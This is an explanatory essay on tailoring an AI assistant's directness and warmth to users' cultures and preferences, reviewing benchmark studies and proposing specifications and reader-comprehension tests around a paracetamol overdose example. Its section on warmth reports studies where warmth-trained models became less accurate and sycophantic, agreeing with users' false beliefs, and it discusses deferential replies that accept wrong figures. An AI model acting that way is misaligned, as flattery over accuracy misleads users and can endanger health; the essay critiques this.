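Squared error penalizes an assistant equally for being too blunt or too gentle by the same amount, but the consequences depend on the task. An assistant that is too blunt about the nurse's cover letter may annoy her, while one that is too gentle about a drug dose could harm a patient. Squaring also makes one miss of 0.5 count as much as 25 misses of 0.1, and whether it should is a value judgment.

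The score also equates serving people well with giving them what they want. Someone who never wants to be contradicted would have an error of zero with an assistant that never contradicts them. And it uses one fixed preference per person, although someone may want blunt comments on a spreadsheet and gentle ones on a poem.

Adaptation has some drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. The nurse might resent an assistant that treats her as a typical Korean, even if it guesses correctly. She might also dislike having to reveal her background, or wonder whether a colleague got a franker answer. A directness value of 0.8 also has no clear meaning until someone describes the behavior it stands for, since people judge directness against those around them.

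### Can models portray a culture?

Several research teams have tried to make models more culturally appropriate, but a model that imitates people from a country won't necessarily serve them well. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) introduced CulturalPersonas, a benchmark with 500 questions each for Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. They had GPT-4o draw ten norms per country from academic papers and write everyday scenarios based on them. Two students from each country checked the norms and a sample of the scenarios.

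In one Brazilian scenario, a footballer misses a crucial shot in a local game in Rio. The agreeableness question is how the player might regain the team's trust, and the answers range from openly admitting the mistake to avoiding eye contact and dodging responsibility.

The researchers told three models to imagine being born and raised in one of the countries, and gave them two of its norms. They compared the models' trait scores with those of people from that country who had taken an online personality test. The models' scores were closer to people's on the new questions than on existing tests. The gap was 12% to 34% smaller with multiple-choice answers, depending on the country and the test, and 4% to 17% smaller when the models wrote their own answers.

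Questions about local life evidently help a model portray local people, but a Japanese user may not want an assistant with the personality of an average Japanese person, just as a shy patient may well prefer a talkative doctor. The human data are also uneven, with 212,625 Americans but only 98 Saudis. And because people in different countries use rating scales differently, a model that matches a country's average scores may partly be copying how people there use the scales.

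### Starting from culture and adjusting for personality

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HiCAP*, trained a model to write dialogue that fits both a culture and an individual's Big Five profile. They added gates, which control how strongly each layer of the network changes the model's internal representation of the text. The setting of a gate is

$$g = (1 - \alpha)\,m + \alpha\,r$$

where *m* is a baseline that depends only on the culture, and *r* depends on the personality profile and the text so far. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and rises in deeper layers, so personality has more influence there. During training, a penalty discourages the average gate setting from moving far from *m*.

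This resembles starting from a country default and then adjusting for the individual, which the invented example suggests is a good approach when there are few clues. But the penalty favors staying close to the cultural baseline, so it could be a drawback for people whose wishes are far from their country's average.

HiCAP's replies to the CulturalPersonas scenarios shared slightly more wording with the reference answers than GPT-4o's did, scoring 0.176 against 0.171 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other language models almost always rated HiCAP's replies as fluent and coherent. Neither result measures whether a user in Brazil or India would like HiCAP's manner better, since a fluent reply that resembles the reference could still sound condescending.

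When nobody has supplied a profile, HiCAP guesses the person's culture and personality from the conversation. The researchers tested the personality guesses on dialogue from Chinese television dramas. HiCAP correctly classified characters as high or low on a trait about 71% of the time on average, but only 57% of the time for openness and 60% for neuroticism. Random guessing would be right half the time. An assistant would do better to ask users how they want feedback than to choose a style on such weak evidence. The HiCAP paper warns against hard-coding "typical personalities" for cultures and recommends that users control their own settings.

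### National norms against personal choice

A user can know the local norm and still prefer to ignore it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested what models do in such cases. In one example, a user who values honesty asks whether to correct a coworker in public where people favor indirect feedback. The model has to either follow the norm or allow the user's preference.

Six fairly small models behaved very differently from one another. Mistral nearly always followed the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred not to, while Llama often allowed the preference. The country influenced the models' choices more than people's age or gender did. On average, models allowed personal preferences more readily in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones.

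A frank person in Seoul could get advice to conform where an equally frank person in Chicago would get advice to speak up. Some difference might be sensible if speaking up really has worse consequences in Seoul. But the models could also be overestimating how strict Korean norms are, and the user would have no easy way to tell.

The researchers also gave scenarios of this kind to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked them what they would do and what was socially appropriate. The country in the scenario was the best predictor of whether people followed the norm, so it would be wrong to ignore national norms altogether.

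However, compatriots agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. They may have relied on simpler ideas about countries they knew less well. A rule such as "Indians prefer indirect feedback" could therefore seem more obvious to a developer in California than to Indians.

Describing the participant to the model did not reliably help. When Borah and colleagues told models to assume a participant's country, age and gender, the average gap between model and human rates of allowing preferences fell from 0.28 to 0.22 for OLMo but rose from 0.09 to 0.13 for DeepSeek. The models also did poorly at recognizing which scenarios people disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

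These scenarios allowed only two answers, but a good adviser might suggest correcting the coworker in private. GPT-4o also invented the preferences, and the study covered advice on how users should behave, not how an assistant should talk to them. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that a model will treat someone more appropriately if it is told their nationality.

Adapting to the request avoids some of this guesswork. In *Persona Learning from Feedback*, Shen, Xia and colleagues trained separate add-ons that make a model warm or impersonal, and concise or thorough. A classifier reads the request and selects one add-on or a compatible pair. If it finds no clear preference, the model answers as usual. Other models rated these replies as fitting users' preferences better than replies from a model that was only given a description of the desired style. But the researchers had written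 the preferences into the requests, and real users often leave them out.

### Bilingual and migrant users

Country defaults also require the developer to decide which country a user belongs to. The nurse could count as Korean, Canadian or simply English-speaking. HiCAP assigns each person one cultural category, which poorly fits someone who has spent half their life in each of two countries.

An assistant can't reliably choose a trait profile from the user's language alone. People in Lagos, Delhi and Chicago may all write in English but expect different manners from an assistant. One person may also use English for work and Korean for family matters, and might want either the customary manner of each language or the same frankness in both.

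The invented example gives an idea of how many wrong assignments a developer could tolerate. Getting the other country's default adds 0.5² = 0.25 to a user's expected squared error. If a share *q* of all users get the wrong default, the average error is

$$0.0625 + 0.25\,q$$

One profile at 0.6 has an average error of 0.1225, so country defaults do worse once *q* exceeds 0.24. Below that level they still help on average, but they harm the people they misclassify. Someone from A who gets B's default has an expected error of 0.3125, three times what they would have with the single profile.

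A developer could move the two defaults closer together to protect these users, but everyone else would benefit less. A better remedy is to tell users what the assistant has assumed and let them change it. The nurse can't correct a setting she doesn't know about, and may conclude that the assistant is vague.

### Can an assistant be warmer without being less accurate?

Giving an assistant fixed commitments and an adaptable manner will work only if developers can change its manner without affecting what it tells people. They can't assume this. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to give warmer replies. On tasks that included factual and medical questions, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models.

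The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user seemed sad. Their scores on standard ability tests barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models to be colder and did not find the same loss of accuracy, so the additional training alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. Perhaps the models had learned from human writing that people often leave a mistake uncorrected when they comfort someone.

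This is good evidence of a risk, but it doesn't mean that warmth must reduce accuracy. A different training method could reward replies that are both kind and correct. Until a developer has checked, though, a warmer default for one country could also be less accurate. Claude already tends to be warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English. Its answers in those languages may be just as accurate, but testing only its manner would not show that.

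Deference creates a similar problem because the word covers several kinds of behavior. An assistant can address a user formally and leave the final decision to them without accepting a wrong figure. But a model told only to "be deferential" might do all three.

Agreement with errors is no help to a manager whose staff are already afraid to mention problems, even if the manager prefers formal language.

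### How to specify "direct"

A developer can avoid much of this confusion by describing what the assistant must do. Suppose a user asks for help with their father's medicine schedule. Four times a day, it lists two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets and a cold powder containing another 500 milligrams of paracetamol. That makes 6 grams a day, well above the usual adult maximum of 4 grams.

A blunt reply might be:

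> This schedule is dangerous. It adds up to 6 grams of paracetamol a day, and the maximum for most adults is 4. I recommend leaving out the cold powder.

A gentler one might be:

> It's kind of you to organize this for your father, and the schedule is easy to read. I'm sorry to raise a problem, but the tablets and the powder both contain paracetamol, and together they come to 6 grams a day. The maximum for most adults is 4 grams, and more can seriously damage the liver, so the powder should come off the schedule.

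Both replies identify the error, make its seriousness clear and tell the user what to do. A third reply might praise the schedule and suggest asking a pharmacist about the powder "at some point". That reply would be polite, but the user could easily give their father an overdose before asking.

The specification could separate what must stay the same from what may change:

| Part of the reply | Required for every user | May vary |
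|---|---|---|
| The error | Say that both medicines contain paracetamol and the total is too high | Whether praise or an apology comes first |
| Its seriousness | Make clear that the dose could cause serious harm | How bluntly to word the warning |
| The action | Tell the user to leave out the powder | Whether to phrase this as an instruction or a polite request |
| Forms of address | Use forms that are correct in the language | The level of formality and the honorifics for the user and their father |

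Hedges need particular care because they can express either politeness or doubt. "I'm afraid this is too much" is only polite. "This may be too much" suggests that the assistant is unsure, which is misleading when the arithmetic is clear. The specification should allow hedges that soften the tone without changing how certain the assistant seems. Native speakers of each language would have to decide which phrases qualify.

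The requirements for an assistant should also depend on the stakes. Listing every awkward sentence in a birthday message is unnecessary and would be tiresome in any country. "Always correct mistakes that could cause serious harm" is a better universal rule than "always be direct".

### Testing whether people understood

A specification like this is useful only if readers understand the replies as the developer intended. Doctors sometimes check understanding by asking patients to explain instructions back in their own words. A developer could test an assistant in the same way:

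1. Prepare several tasks with a serious error, some with a trivial one and some with none.
2. Have the assistant write a plain, a softened and a merely hinted reply to each task with an error, plus an ordinary reply to the others. It should do this in every language under test.
3. Show each native reader one reply to a given task, chosen at random, then take it away.
4. Ask the reader to write, in the same language, what the assistant told them and what they would do next.
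5. Have other native speakers, who don't know which version the reader saw, check the answer against a list of the essential points.
6. Ask the reader separately whether the reply was respectful and whether they would want others like it.

The tasks without errors would show whether readers report a problem just because they expect one. Tasks with trivial errors would show whether a blunt reply makes a small mistake seem serious. Asking readers what to do next is better than asking them to rate seriousness from 1 to 5, because people use rating scales differently. Readers should include migrants and people reading in a second language, and the developer should report their results separately.

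Suppose 400 readers in one country see each version of the reply about paracetamol, with these invented results:

| Version | Explained the overdose | Would leave out the powder | Found the reply respectful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 98% | 58% |
| Softened | 95% | 93% | 86% |
| Hinted | 41% | 22% | 91% |

If the developer chose the hinted reply because most people found it respectful, 78% of readers would not leave out the powder, so that reply fails however well people like it. The softened reply is much better, but 7% of its readers would still not follow the advice, compared with 2% for the plain reply. A developer could reasonably use the plain reply for medicines in this country and the softened reply for cover letters.
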